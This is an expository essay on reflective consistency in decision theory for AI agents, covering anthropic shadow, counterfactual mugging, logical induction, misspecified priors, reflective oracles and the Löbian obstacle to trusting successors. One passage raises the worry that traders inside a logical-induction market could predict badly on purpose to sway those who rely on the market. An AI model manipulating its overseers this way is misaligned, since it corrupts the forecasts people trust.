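People have also proposed a special way of updating on one's own survival. In a 2010 paper, Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the name "anthropic shadow" to the histories that nobody could observe because they would have killed every observer, and argued that this shadow biases estimates of catastrophic risk. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) makes an early version of this argument and concludes that people tend to underestimate the risk. The correction can be drastic. Max Tegmark and Bostrom wrote in 2005 that if observers take at least 4.6 billion years to evolve, we cannot use Earth's survival for that long to rule out, even with 99% confidence, that a typical cosmic neighbourhood is sterilised every thousand years.

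In *Anthropically Blind*, Christopher King argues that anyone who uses this correction would choose in advance not to use it. He imagines a coin with sides marked zero and one. You think the coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land zero. Before each flip, you state the probability of a one, and a friend receives cookies based on your accuracy, as measured by a proper scoring rule. If the coin lands one, you die, but your friend still gets the cookies.

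Suppose the first seven flips all land zero. Someone who applies the correction says this is no evidence, since they couldn't have observed anything else, and still gives a one a probability of 25%. By Bayes' rule, seven zeros are 128 times as likely if the coin always lands zero as if it is fair, so the chance that it is fair is now 1/129 and the chance of a one is 1/258. If you choose a policy for your later self before the first flip, planning to say 1/258 after seven zeros has a higher expected score than planning to say 25%. The difference is about 30 on a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1,000.

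The same fault exposes you to a Dutch book, if your estate settles the bets when you die. Before the first flip, you would charge about 0.004 for a ticket on the eighth flip landing one, valid only if you survive the first seven. If you survive and apply the correction, you buy the ticket back for 0.25. With a suitable side bet on your survival, you or your estate will lose about 0.12 whatever happens.

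King's general argument replaces death with a state in which the agent still exists but can do nothing. The world goes on exactly as it would have if the agent had died, and every outcome keeps its value, so the best policy is the same. But an agent that exists in every outcome has no reason to correct for survival.

Commenters tested the argument with other games. In one, you flip several coins and die only if they all land on one. With two coins, you might survive many flips and still correctly conclude that the next has a 1 in 4 chance of killing you, because you have seen each coin land on one, though never both together. King agreed with the calculation but noted that it would be the same if the coins revealed a diamond instead of killing you. The probability you assign depends on how much you have learned about each coin.

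Another commenter argued that survival teaches a player of Russian roulette nothing useful, because evidence that would justify stopping arrives only when it is too late. This is often true, but survival can be evidence about the gun even when it is useless for a particular decision. Suppose a revolver has either one or five loaded chambers out of six, with equal probability, and the player spins it before each shot. Surviving one shot raises the probability of the safer gun to 5/6 and lowers the risk of the next shot from 50% to about 28%. Someone who had to take the first shot might then have good reason to accept a second that they would otherwise have refused.

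King says that if a dangerous machine broke down every time someone tried to start it, such absurdly lucky escapes would be evidence of something protecting us, which he calls an anthropic angel. The more often it protects us, the more we should trust it, whereas someone who believes in the anthropic shadow would remain afraid.

The same reasoning can lead to strange behaviour. In *Learning Russian Roulette*, you remember playing the game many times, with one bullet in six chambers, and surviving every time, while about a sixth of other people's shots killed them. One hypothesis is that you face the same risk as everyone else, and another is that you always survive. Each survival multiplies the odds in favour of the second by 6/5. If you initially gave the second hypothesis one chance in a million, it would be the more probable after 76 shots, and you might reasonably go on playing. If you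 initially gave it no chance, you would never come to believe it. Both responses are consistent over time, so the test rules out neither.

King admits that his argument also has a gap. The argument requires an earlier self who could have chosen a policy before the danger arose. Nobody alive today could have done this before the asteroid impacts and eruptions in Earth's distant past, and people born after the Cold War couldn't have done it for nuclear war either. An agent that treats its own birth as a special case may be wrong, but it doesn't violate any plan it made.

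*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) rejects the correction for these cases on other grounds. Suppose a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each generation, and life on Earth has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In histories where life survives, eruptions happen in about one generation in 11. Ćirković and colleagues took this to mean that the geological record makes the risk look 5.5 times smaller than it is.

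Thomas replies that this leaves out what survival itself tells us, which is that eruptions are probably rare. Suppose the record shows one eruption in 11 generations, which life survived. If the chance of an eruption in each generation is *P*, the probability of that history is

$$P(1-P)^{10} \times 0.1$$

The 0.1 is the same for every value of *P*, so it doesn't affect which value fits best. The record is about 72 times as likely if *P* is 1/11 as if *P* is 1/2. The two effects cancel, and the observed frequency is as good a guide as it would be for a coin.

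To show that the observer's own survival doesn't matter, Thomas imagines Jill, a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She can use Earth's record to estimate the risk of eruptions. Jack, an Earthling, can know everything she does about both planets, and differs only in knowing that he is Jack. It's hard to see why that would make eruptions more likely. Thomas concedes that one could dispute the premise that ordinary reasoning about chances takes priority over theories about how likely one was to be any particular observer. So for events before our birth, the case against the shadow depends on a view about evidence, and reflective consistency alone doesn't establish that case.

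### When an agent would rather not act on what it learns

In the cases so far, an agent that reflects in advance wants a successor that updates by Bayes' rule and then does whatever looks best. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* describes a situation where the agent doesn't want this. Omega, an honest and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if you would have paid on tails. You learn this after the coin has landed tails.

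Paying now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth

$$0.5 \times 10{,}000 - 0.5 \times 100 = 4{,}950$$

and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. An agent that knew of the game in advance and could rewrite itself would therefore build a successor that pays. One commenter made this more intuitive by imagining that the coin had landed heads and Omega had apologised, explaining that it would have handed over $10,000 if you were the sort of person who pays.

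Brown's proof doesn't cover this case because it assumes that what an agent gets in each possible world depends on what its successor does in that world. Here, the payment on heads depends on what the successor would do on tails, so the agent can't find the best policy by choosing the best action for each piece of evidence separately.

An updateless agent picks the policy that its prior rates best and keeps to it whatever it later observes. It pays Omega, and it does this without any confusion about how the coin landed. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* reports that causal and evidential decision theory, the two standard accounts of rational choice, both say to refuse, while updateless decision theory says to pay. (If Omega had used an uncalculated digit of π instead of a coin, the agent would also have to decide how much of its own arithmetic to disregard.)

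The payer's advantage is clearest in a symmetrical version of the game. Whichever way the coin lands, Omega asks the agent for $100, then gives it $10,000 if it would also have paid had the coin landed the other way. An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 richer and one that always refuses gets nothing, regardless of the agent's prior for heads.

In Nesov's original game, the prior decides everything. If an agent gives heads a probability of 0.001, it values the policy of paying at

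$$0.001 \times 10{,}000 - 0.999 \times 100 = -89.9$$

and so it would build a successor that refuses. The policies break even when heads has a probability of about 1 in 101. An agent on either side of that line would want to keep its own policy, and comparing its plans with each other won't tell it whether its probability for heads is reasonable.

The prior over predictors matters too. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* proposed No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. If you expect to meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega is worth $4,950(1 − *p*) and refusing is worth $10,000*p*. Paying is better only if *p* is below about one third.

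An updateless agent has to weigh both Omega and No-mega by its original probabilities, even after it has met Omega. Some commenters answered that anyone who has met Omega can stop worrying about No-mega. Another asked why an agent should use its old prior at all when it has a posterior based on more evidence. But if an agent could dismiss No-mega because it has seen Omega, it could also dismiss heads because it has seen tails, and then it would refuse to pay.

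This can make a mistake in the prior very expensive. Suppose the coin had only a one in a thousand chance of landing heads, but the agent's prior treats every coin as fair. The coin lands tails, and Omega repeats its offer every day based on that one toss. An agent that acts on its updated beliefs sees the tails and refuses, so it loses nothing despite its mistake. The updateless agent pays $100 every day because it still acts on a prior that gives heads a probability of one half.

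The updateless agent can respond to evidence, since a policy can specify different actions for different observations. If its prior had allowed for loaded coins, its policy might have been to stop paying once someone showed that this one was loaded. But its prior rules out loaded coins, so it treats an inspector's report as irrelevant and goes on paying. The other agent has the same prior and would also dismiss the report, but it doesn't need the report to stop paying, because it has already updated on how the coin landed.

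## Can an agent correct its prior by thinking longer?

The proof that an agent will keep its own prior assumes that it has worked out everything the prior implies. No physical agent can do that. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is 7, that fact follows from the rules of arithmetic, and the laws of probability require an agent to be at least as sure of a conclusion as of whatever implies it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, point out that a perfect Bayesian must then be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2. An agent that hasn't calculated the digit would do better to give 7 a probability of about 10%. Such an agent has logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about facts that follow from what it knows but that it hasn't computed.

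An agent like this can reasonably prefer other probabilities to its own, and Demski's example in *Reflective Bayesianism* is factoring. Suppose an agent's plans depend on whether the smaller prime factor of 8,051 ends in 3. It hasn't factored the number and gives the claim a probability of 50%, so it expects a squared error of 0.25. It also has a factoring program that it believes is right 99% of the time. If it simply adopts the program's answer with full confidence, it expects an error of 0.01, so it would build a successor that runs the program. (The factors are 83 and 97.)

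If someone had simply proposed that the agent become certain the factor ends in 3, the agent would have expected an error of 0.5 and refused. It accepts the same certainty from the program because it doesn't yet know what the program will print and expects the answer to be right whatever it is. An agent copies a trusted forecaster for the same reason, but running the program requires no new observation of the outside world.

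Running the program corrects a mistake about arithmetic. The anti-Laplacian agent could also run it, check the answer by multiplying 83 by 97, and still expect white after every run of red. So more thinking can correct a prior only if a computation could expose what is wrong with it.

### Using a prior and endorsing it

Demski distinguishes simple belief in a way of reasoning from reflective belief in it. A simple Bayesian reasons by updating a prior. A reflective Bayesian also accepts whatever would have to be true for this to be the right way to reason. Similarly, people who use set theory believe that it is consistent, although set theory cannot prove this unless it is inconsistent. The two kinds of belief can conflict. For example, someone who judges everything by its consequences might conclude that people do more good when they follow some other moral theory. On Demski's account, a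 reasoner is reflectively consistent only if the system it uses is also the one it endorses.

He thinks Bayesians used to overestimate their own consistency because they relied on assumptions they had stopped noticing. The strongest of these is that one's own prior is the best possible, as if it recorded how often each kind of universe really occurs. Hardly anyone would say this outright, but the proof that no known rival looks better makes it easy to assume.

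A more cautious empiricist admits that other people may have better probabilities, but holds that an agent can improve its own only by observing something. The factoring example is a counterexample for any agent with limited computing power. Demski can see how to justify the empiricist's claim only for an agent with unlimited computation.

Another assumption is realizability, that the true description of the world is among the agent's hypotheses. If it is, the agent will usually become confident of it fairly quickly and make good decisions from then on. Demski's best argument for realizability is that the universe is intelligible, perhaps because everything physical is computable, or at least because mathematics can describe it. He accepts that there is strong evidence that mathematics can describe the universe, but thinks this would still be a fact about our universe that could have been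 otherwise.

A weaker assumption than realizability is that some hypothesis predicts better than the others, even if all of them are false. This assumption suits an AI, which has to predict the world with computable methods whether or not the world is computable. But it fails even for an ordinary coin, as the next example shows.

Finally, an agent might endorse its probabilities because it is calibrated, meaning that things it gives an 80% chance happen 80% of the time. If a sequence runs 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, an agent that gives each digit an even chance is calibrated, although it has missed the pattern. An agent that always gives 1 a probability of 1/3 is miscalibrated, but it could notice that its figure is too low and raise it without spotting the alternation. Correction isn't always this easy, even for an agent that knows it is miscalibrated. The agent might not know in which direction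 it errs, and the correction might itself depart from Bayes' rule. Demski adds that staying calibrated in general is computationally hard.

### A fair coin that the prior rules out

Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either 1/3 or 2/3 of the time, and gives the two hypotheses equal probability. The coin is actually fair. Each head is twice as likely on the 2/3 hypothesis, and each tail is twice as likely on the 1/3 hypothesis, so the odds in favour of 2/3 are

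$$\frac{P(2/3 \mid \text{flips})}{P(1/3 \mid \text{flips})} = 2^{\,\text{heads} - \text{tails}}$$

With a fair coin, the difference between the number of heads and tails grows roughly as the square root of the number of flips. After 10,000 flips it is typically around 100, which makes the odds between the agent's two false hypotheses about 2<sup>100</sup>, or 10<sup>30</sup>, to one. The agent has about a 94% chance of being more than 99% sure of one of them, and which one depends only on chance.

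The agent's beliefs never settle, however long it watches. The difference between the number of heads and tails is a random walk, and a random walk of this kind returns to zero infinitely often. Each time it does, the agent is back at even odds, and the next flip moves it to 2/3 confidence in one of the hypotheses.

Statisticians have known for decades that this can happen. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when every hypothesis is false, the posterior may concentrate on several hypotheses without converging to any one of them. Giordano (2025), in *Bayesian plug–in estimators and model selection*, describes the same failure with hypotheses of 0.45 and 0.55. These are much closer to the truth, but a surplus of 100 heads after 10,000 flips still gives odds of about 500 million to one.

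Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, mention studies in which biologists reconstructing evolutionary trees from genetic data became overconfident in the same way. They prove that, under mild conditions, if two models are equally wrong, one of them ends up with a probability near 1 with enough data, and each is equally likely to be that model. Their remedy, bagging, is to draw many random samples from the data with replacement, compute a posterior for each sample, and average the posteriors. If the samples are much smaller than the full data set, though not too small, each model's average probability settles at 1/2.

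The table compares several methods on a record of 5,050 heads and 4,950 tails. The last column gives the expected squared error on the next flip if the coin is fair.

| Method | Probability of heads on the next flip | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule with the two false hypotheses | 0.67 | 0.278 |
| The same hypotheses, held at even odds | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| The same hypotheses, bagged with samples of 1,000 flips | 0.54 | 0.252 |
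| Bayes' rule with a fair coin added at one chance in 10<sup>100</sup> | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.505 | 0.250 |

The fourth row works because the record is about 10<sup>240</sup> times as likely if the coin is fair as it is if the 2/3 hypothesis is true, so even an extremely small prior probability for the truth would have been enough. The agent is stuck because its prior leaves out the fair-coin hypothesis, just as the anti-Laplacian agent's prior leaves out Laplace's rule.

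### Could the agent come to want a change?

Before the first flip, the agent expects a successor that updates to learn the coin's bias and reduce its squared error to about 0.222. It expects an error of 0.25 from a successor that stays at even odds, so it prefers the one that updates. After the 10,000 flips, it is certain of the 2/3 hypothesis and makes the same choice. It may notice that 5,050 heads is very unlikely under the 2/3 hypothesis, which predicts about 6,667, or 34 standard deviations more. But the other hypothesis fits slightly worse, and Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the agent has.

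Demski says a simple Bayesian can recognise that its beliefs might swing forever, and so prefer to settle at even odds or, better, to add the fair coin to its hypotheses. A human statistician could certainly do this, because their doubts about a model aren't part of the model. It's harder to see how the agent described here could. It can prove that it would do badly if the coin were fair, but it gives that possibility no weight, so the proof doesn't affect its choice of successor.

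Demski's *Radical Probabilism* (2020) contains an imaginary debate on this point between the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and a Bayesian who doesn't mind behaving badly in a world the prior rules out. Jeffrey replies that the real world is never among an agent's hypotheses because it is too big to write down. Even ideal agents face this limit. If two of them played rock-paper-scissors, neither could perfectly predict the other, because each could anticipate the other's prediction and do something else. The Bayesian answers that an agent needs only a best hypothesis, such as treating the opponent's moves as random, and that Laplace's rule would have handled the coin.

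Jeffrey then proposes a coin that lands heads 5 times, tails 25 times, heads 125 times, with each run five times as long as the last. If an agent used Laplace's rule, its estimate of the chance of heads would swing between about 1/6 and 5/6 forever. The Bayesian could add a hypothesis to cover this sequence, but Jeffrey could then invent another sequence. Demski isn't sure who would win, but suspects that any general prior guaranteed to settle down would be either very crude or impossible to compute.

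This is a good reason for designers to worry about what a prior omits. They might, for example, add a catch-all hypothesis that gives a probability of 0.48 to whatever the agent observes next. After the 10,000 flips, the catch-all would fit the record about 10<sup>63</sup> times better than the 2/3 hypothesis. The agent would learn that its other hypotheses were wrong, though not what the right one was. But the agent with only two hypotheses has no reason to add the catch-all itself.

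Jeffrey's radical probabilism drops the requirement that every rational change of belief be a Bayesian response to an observation. The Dutch book argument for Bayesian updating works only if the bookmaker knows how the agent will respond to the evidence. An agent that can predict its response has to follow Bayes' rule or something close to it, but an agent that hasn't finished thinking often can't predict its response. Radical probabilism lets such an agent end up with almost any beliefs, provided that they eventually settle and that the agent doesn't expect them to move in a particular direction.

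Demski uses another bookmaker to defend the demand that beliefs settle. This bookmaker buys tickets from the agent when its probability is low and sells them back when it is high. Our coin agent would sell a ticket on the 2/3 hypothesis for 1/3 when tails led by one, buy it back for 2/3 when heads led by one, and lose 1/3 each time. An outsider would see that something was wrong, but the agent wouldn't expect the losses. It expects one hypothesis to win for good, after which the bookmaker might hold a worthless ticket. An ordinary Dutch book costs the agent money in every world it considers possible, whereas this one is certain to succeed only in a world the agent has ruled out. The demand that beliefs settle is therefore stricter than anything the agent would impose on itself by consulting its prior.

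Even a radical probabilist cannot raise a probability from zero. It could learn to keep its predictions from swinging and give heads a probability near 1/2, which is just as good for betting on the next flip. But it would still be certain that the coin was biased.

### An agent that is certain 51 is prime

In an online discussion of which flaws an AI would remove from itself, one participant imagined an agent that is rational except that its designers have made it certain that 51 is prime. It can never revise this belief. But when it builds a successor, it sees no need to write the claim into the successor's prior, because it thinks any intelligent agent could work out such a simple fact. The successor checks, finds that 51 is 3 × 17, and so avoids the error.

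This seems right, but the parent hasn't rejected its prior. It expects a successor without the built-in claim to do just as well, so it drops the claim out of indifference or to avoid the work of copying it. In the terms used for the satisficer, the parent is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. The error disappears because the parent wrongly predicts the result of the check.

The example therefore depends on the successor being able to check the claim before it matters, and on the parent expecting the check to confirm it. To test whether 51 is prime, the successor only has to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and 7. The parent would want to build the claim in if the successor had to use the number before it had time for these divisions, or if the parent thought that copying the claim took less work than repeating the check.

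Now take the agent certain that the urn started with five red balls and five white. Three red balls have come out, and its successor must bet on the fourth immediately. A successor that began with even odds on the two hypotheses would give red a probability of 67% and bet on red. The parent thinks this bet has a 2/7 chance of winning. It expects a successor with its own certainty to bet on white and win with probability 5/7, so it passes the certainty on.

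If the successor could look inside the urn for free before betting, the parent would not object to leaving the claim out, since it expects the successor to see two red balls and five white ones. So a false belief about the physical world can disappear just as a false belief about arithmetic can. But most beliefs that matter in a prior are harder to check. A successor facing Pascal's mugger would have to decide before it could check the threat, and the anti-Laplacian agent would expect a successor using Laplace's rule to draw the wrong conclusion even from years of evidence.

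### Logical induction and self-trust

An agent that is uncertain about logic needs some way to assign probabilities to claims before it finds a proof. Garrabrant and colleagues proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They treat the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a claim pays $1 if the claim is true, so a probability of 50% means anyone can buy or sell the share for 50 cents. Meanwhile, a slow process of deduction proves more and more theorems. The agent is a logical inductor if no trader using an efficient algorithm can make unlimited profits by trading at these prices while risking only a limited amount.

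The condition is a weaker version of immunity to Dutch books. An agent fully immune to Dutch books would have to know every logical truth, since a bookmaker could profit by betting on any theorem the agent didn't know. A logical inductor has to withstand only efficient traders, and the paper gives an algorithm that does this. If an easily computed pattern predicts which claims will turn out to be true, the prices must come to reflect it, or a trader would get rich by exploiting it. The agent can therefore become confident of theorems long before it could prove them.

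A logical inductor also cannot remain certain of something that it can neither prove nor disprove. Suppose its probability for such a claim kept falling towards zero. A trader could buy one share when the price fell below 50 cents, another below 25 cents, another below 12.5 cents, and so on. The trader could eventually own any number of shares for at most $1 in total, and since nothing disproves the claim, each share might still be worth $1. The prices of a logical inductor don't allow such profits, so the probability has to stop somewhere above zero.

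A logical inductor is the best available example of an agent that corrects false certainties by thinking. But the criterion it satisfies concerns the long run, so it places no limit on how bad the agent's beliefs are on any particular day, or in its first million years. One could set every probability to zero on the 23rd day, and the sequence of beliefs would still qualify. No computable formula can give how long to wait before the agent is nearly certain of a given theorem. If one existed, a program could use it to decide whether any claim was provable, which is impossible. Garrabrant and colleagues also note that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't make decisions, even about what to think about next.

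Logical inductors also come to trust their own future thinking. On average, they expect their later probability for a claim to equal their present one. This alone wouldn't amount to trust. An agent at 50% might expect to work out the truth tomorrow and then react insanely, becoming certain of the claim if it is false and certain of its negation if it is true. Its expected later probability would still be 50%. A stronger theorem rules this out. Roughly,

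$$P_{\text{now}}(\phi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\phi) > p) \gtrsim p$$

where φ is a claim and the sign ≳ means "at least, apart from an error that shrinks to nothing over time". If the agent learns that it will later be more than 95% sure of something, it becomes at least about 95% sure now. (The exact theorem blurs the threshold slightly to cope with claims about the agent's own probabilities.) This resembles van Fraassen's Reflection, but it applies to what the agent will conclude by thinking as well as to what it will observe.

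An agent with this property would welcome a successor identical to itself except that it has had longer to think. That goes beyond the self-endorsement argument, in which the agent approves only of learning from observations. But the agent's trust is in its own way of thinking. Demski describes a radical probabilist as trusting a "virtuous epistemic process", which excludes a pill that scrambles its beliefs. He also notes that two such agents can both be perfectly rational and never trust each other, however long either thinks. Each would prefer its own successor to the other's, just as ordinary Bayesians prefer their own priors.

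Being able to trust the market in the long run also may not help with a decision that has to be made soon. A commenter on a post by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the inventors of logical induction, argued that some traders might have their own aims and predict badly on purpose to influence whoever relied on the market. If so, we couldn't trust the prices at a given time, even if the agent had already run long enough to learn every logical fact that we know.

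### When more thinking conflicts with keeping to a policy

Thinking longer causes a particular problem for an updateless agent. *Reflective Bayesianism* finds several mistakes in a simple argument that such an agent is always reflectively consistent. According to that argument, the agent keeps to the policy that its prior rates best, so no other policy can look better to it, and it never wants to become anything else.

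An agent with limited computation may not know which policy it will choose. Suppose that if it finishes its calculation, it will choose a policy worth 100 by its prior. Before doing the calculation, it thinks it is equally likely to end up with a policy worth 100 or one worth 40. It therefore values finishing the calculation at 70, and would rather commit now to a simple policy that it knows is worth 80. The simple argument uses 100, the policy's average value over all the worlds in the prior, but the agent has to act on its estimate of 70.

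The argument also assumes that a rival policy can't contain information the agent lacks, but a successor that factors 8,051 before acting does. The updateless agent may want to become that successor, which could leave it with a completely different policy.

But the agent would prefer its successor not to act on some facts. In the version of counterfactual mugging that uses a digit of π, an agent that hasn't calculated the digit wants its successor to pay. Once it has calculated the digit and found that it lost, it would rather refuse. Benson-Tilsen, in *Open problem*, describes this as a change in what the agent cares about. Before the calculation, it trades off what happens if the digit is even against what happens if it is odd. Afterwards, it gives no weight to the possibility it has ruled out.

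An updateless agent avoids this for ordinary observations, because it never updates the prior it uses to choose its policy. To do the same for calculations, it would need what Benson-Tilsen calls a thin logical prior. This prior would contain a fixed set of logical facts, which wouldn't grow even when the agent computed its probabilities more precisely. It would still have to contain enough information for the agent to predict the consequences of different policies and plan how to use the results of calculations it hasn't yet done. Benson-Tilsen sums up the puzzle by asking "how can you meta-think without doing any actual thinking?" With such a prior, the agent could decide to use the factors of 8,051, whatever they turn out to be, and to pay Omega whichever way the digit comes out.

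A logical inductor can't serve as the thin prior, because its traders do calculations internally and change the prices to reflect the results. Early on, it might give a distant binary digit of some number an even chance of being 1. Later, that probability will be close to 0 or 1, even though nobody told it the answer, and the inductor can no longer provide a sensible estimate of what it would have believed had the calculation come out differently.

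A simpler option is for the agent to compute a small, finite set of beliefs once and use them to decide everything, including what to calculate next. Benson-Tilsen thinks such an agent would probably be stable, but in a fairly trivial way, since all we could say about it is that it does whatever seemed best when it computed those beliefs. If they contained a serious mistake, the agent might never correct it. An agent that thinks for longer before fixing its policy can correct more mistakes, but it will also refuse any bargain that depends on a fact it has already worked out. Benson-Tilsen is willing to accept such refusals for facts that designers build in at the start. The unsolved problem is how to handle facts that the agent learns later.

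## Can a prior describe and trust the agent that holds it?

An agent that plans how to use its own future calculations has to predict what it will do with them, and an agent choosing a successor has to predict what the successor will do. In both cases, the prior has to cover worlds that contain a reasoner like the agent, which even a very broad prior can fail to do.

### A predictor outside its own hypotheses

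A universal prior gives some probability to every hypothesis a computer program could express, and more to those with shorter programs. An agent with this prior seems to account for every possibility.

For any predictor that a computer can run, we can write a program that runs the predictor on the bits so far and outputs whichever bit the predictor rates less likely. The predictor gives each bit of this sequence a probability of at most 1/2, so its squared error is at least 0.25 on every bit. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, so no computable predictor can learn every computable sequence. A predictor based on the universal prior does learn them all, so it can't be computable, and it isn't among its own hypotheses.

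Realizability fails if the world contains another agent of the same design. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) remark in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a Bayesian agent usually needs to be more powerful than its environment.

Game theorists had already encountered this problem. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever and learn about each other by Bayes' rule. They proved that play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing only their own strategy, if each player's prior gives some probability to the strategies the others actually use. They called this condition a grain of truth. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that includes the best responses of players whose priors give some probability to every strategy in the class.

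It is easy to find small classes of strategies that contain a best response to any prior over the class. Suppose two players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate, and every strategy in the class cooperates until some fixed round or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Whatever prior a player has over these strategies, its best response is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect forever, which is also a strategy in the class. But Leike and colleagues point out that the class may no longer contain the best response if it includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move.

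Matching pennies shows why larger classes are difficult. Two players each show one side of a coin. One wins if the sides match, and the other wins if they differ. They can't both predict each other perfectly, so they have to randomise. But a Bayesian has no reason to randomise unless both sides look exactly equally good. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that small random changes to the payoffs almost always break such ties, so the players fail to learn to predict each other.

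### Reflective oracles

*Reflective Oracles* (Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, 2015) proposes a way for programs to predict each other. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers whether a given program will output 1 with a probability above *p*, even if that program consults the oracle too. The oracle has to answer yes if the probability is above *p* and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly *p*, the oracle may answer at random.

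Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program is more likely than not to output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability *q*, the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − *q*. When *q* is above 1/2, the program outputs 1 less than half the time, so the oracle should always have answered no. When *q* is below 1/2, it should always have answered yes. Only *q* = 1/2 is consistent, because the program then outputs 1 exactly half the time, and in that case the oracle may answer at random. The paper proves that consistent answers exist for all programs at once.

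Leike and colleagues used a reflective oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem. Their agents consider every environment that a program with access to the oracle could generate. Such a program can also run an agent's best policy, so the environments can include other agents of the same kind. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues completed the solution for Kalai and Lehrer's original setting in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They also explain why Foster and Young's argument doesn't apply. If a program might never halt, the oracle determines how the missing probability is filled in, and there is enough freedom in how it does so to make two actions exactly equal in value.

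The solution has drawbacks. An agent can use the oracle to estimate a probability as precisely as it likes, but can't always tell whether it is exactly 1/2. No program can compute a reflective oracle, although a program can produce guesses that converge on one. Nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. The agents must also share an oracle, because different reflective oracles can disagree about programs that never halt. Wyeth and colleagues find the assumption of a shared oracle hard to justify for separate agents, but sensible for one agent predicting itself.

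Agents of this kind can still behave very badly. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two agents play matching pennies without knowing the rules. The agent that wins on a match repeatedly plays heads, heads, tails, while its opponent always plays heads. The first agent wins 2/3 of the rounds and its opponent wins 1/3. The first could win every round by always playing heads, and its opponent could do so by repeating tails, tails, heads. Neither tries this because each has what the paper calls a dogmatic prior, under which any departure from the present pattern would very likely end all reward forever. Both priors give the truth some probability, but neither agent ever gathers the evidence that would show the danger isn't real. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, proves more generally that an unlucky or adversarial prior can make a Bayesian agent misbehave drastically.

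One remedy is Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its posterior, and acts for a while as if it were true. Leike and colleagues prove that agents who do this approach an equilibrium even in games they don't know. But a dogmatic agent wouldn't rewrite itself to use Thompson sampling, because under its own prior it would probably lose everything by experimenting.

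*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Each hypothesis describes a whole universe with the agent inside it. Universes that contain similar agents have shorter descriptions, so a prior that favours simplicity leads an agent to treat its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do.

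Suppose such an agent plays one round of a game in which both players get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability *s*, its expected score is 3*s* for cooperating and 5 − 4*s* for defecting. It should therefore cooperate only if *s* is above 5/7, so it cooperates if its prior puts *s* at 0.8 and defects at 0.6. In longer games, Meulemans and colleagues prove that these agents converge to an equilibrium in which each does roughly what is best by its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are.

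### Can an agent trust its successor's proofs?

Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove in a formal theory *T* that the action is safe, and it wants to build a faster successor that follows the same rule. It can't check all the successor's future proofs in advance, so it needs a general guarantee that whatever *T* proves is true. The LessWrong entry *Tiling agents* describes agents that build similar or better versions of themselves in a repeating pattern, and calls their inability to trust each other in this way the Löbian obstacle.

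The obstacle comes from Löb's theorem, which *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Godel-Tarski-Lob Limits* (2026) states as

$$T \vdash (\mathrm{Prov}_T(\varphi) \to \varphi) \;\Longrightarrow\; T \vdash \varphi$$

The symbol ⊢ means "proves", and Prov<sub>*T*</sub>(φ) is the claim, written in the language of *T*, that *T* proves φ. So *T* can prove that its proofs of φ are trustworthy only if it can already prove φ.

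The proof uses a sentence ψ equivalent to "if *T* proves ψ, then φ". If *T* proves ψ, it can also prove that it does, and so it proves φ. *T* can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves that if ψ is provable in *T*, φ is too. Suppose *T* also proves that if it proves φ, then φ is true. Then *T* proves that if it proves ψ, then φ is true. This is equivalent to ψ, so *T* proves ψ, and therefore φ.

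If *T* gave this guarantee for every sentence, it would also prove that 0 = 1. So a parent with a consistent theory can't have the general guarantee, and checking each of the successor's actions individually would defeat the purpose of building one. The parent could trust a successor that used a weaker theory, but then each generation would need a weaker theory than the last.

One reason to demand proof is that small risks add up. If each rewrite has an independent one-in-a-million chance of a disastrous mistake, a million rewrites have a 63% chance of causing at least one. But the total stays small if rewrites get safer quickly enough. For example, risks of 1%, 0.1%, 0.01% and so on add up to just over 1%.

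Probabilities may offer a way around the theorem. *Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) suggests that an agent could consistently accept that everything its theory proves has probability 1. This is weaker than accepting that everything the theory proves is true, because a claim can have probability 1 and still be false. But even to express this weaker claim, the agent must be able to talk about its own probabilities.

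### A sentence about its own probability

Alfred Tarski proved that a language rich enough for arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses this to derive a limit on priors. If a prior definable in arithmetic gave every true sentence of arithmetic a probability of 1, then "has probability 1" would define arithmetical truth. So an agent that can define its own prior in arithmetic can't be certain of every arithmetical truth.

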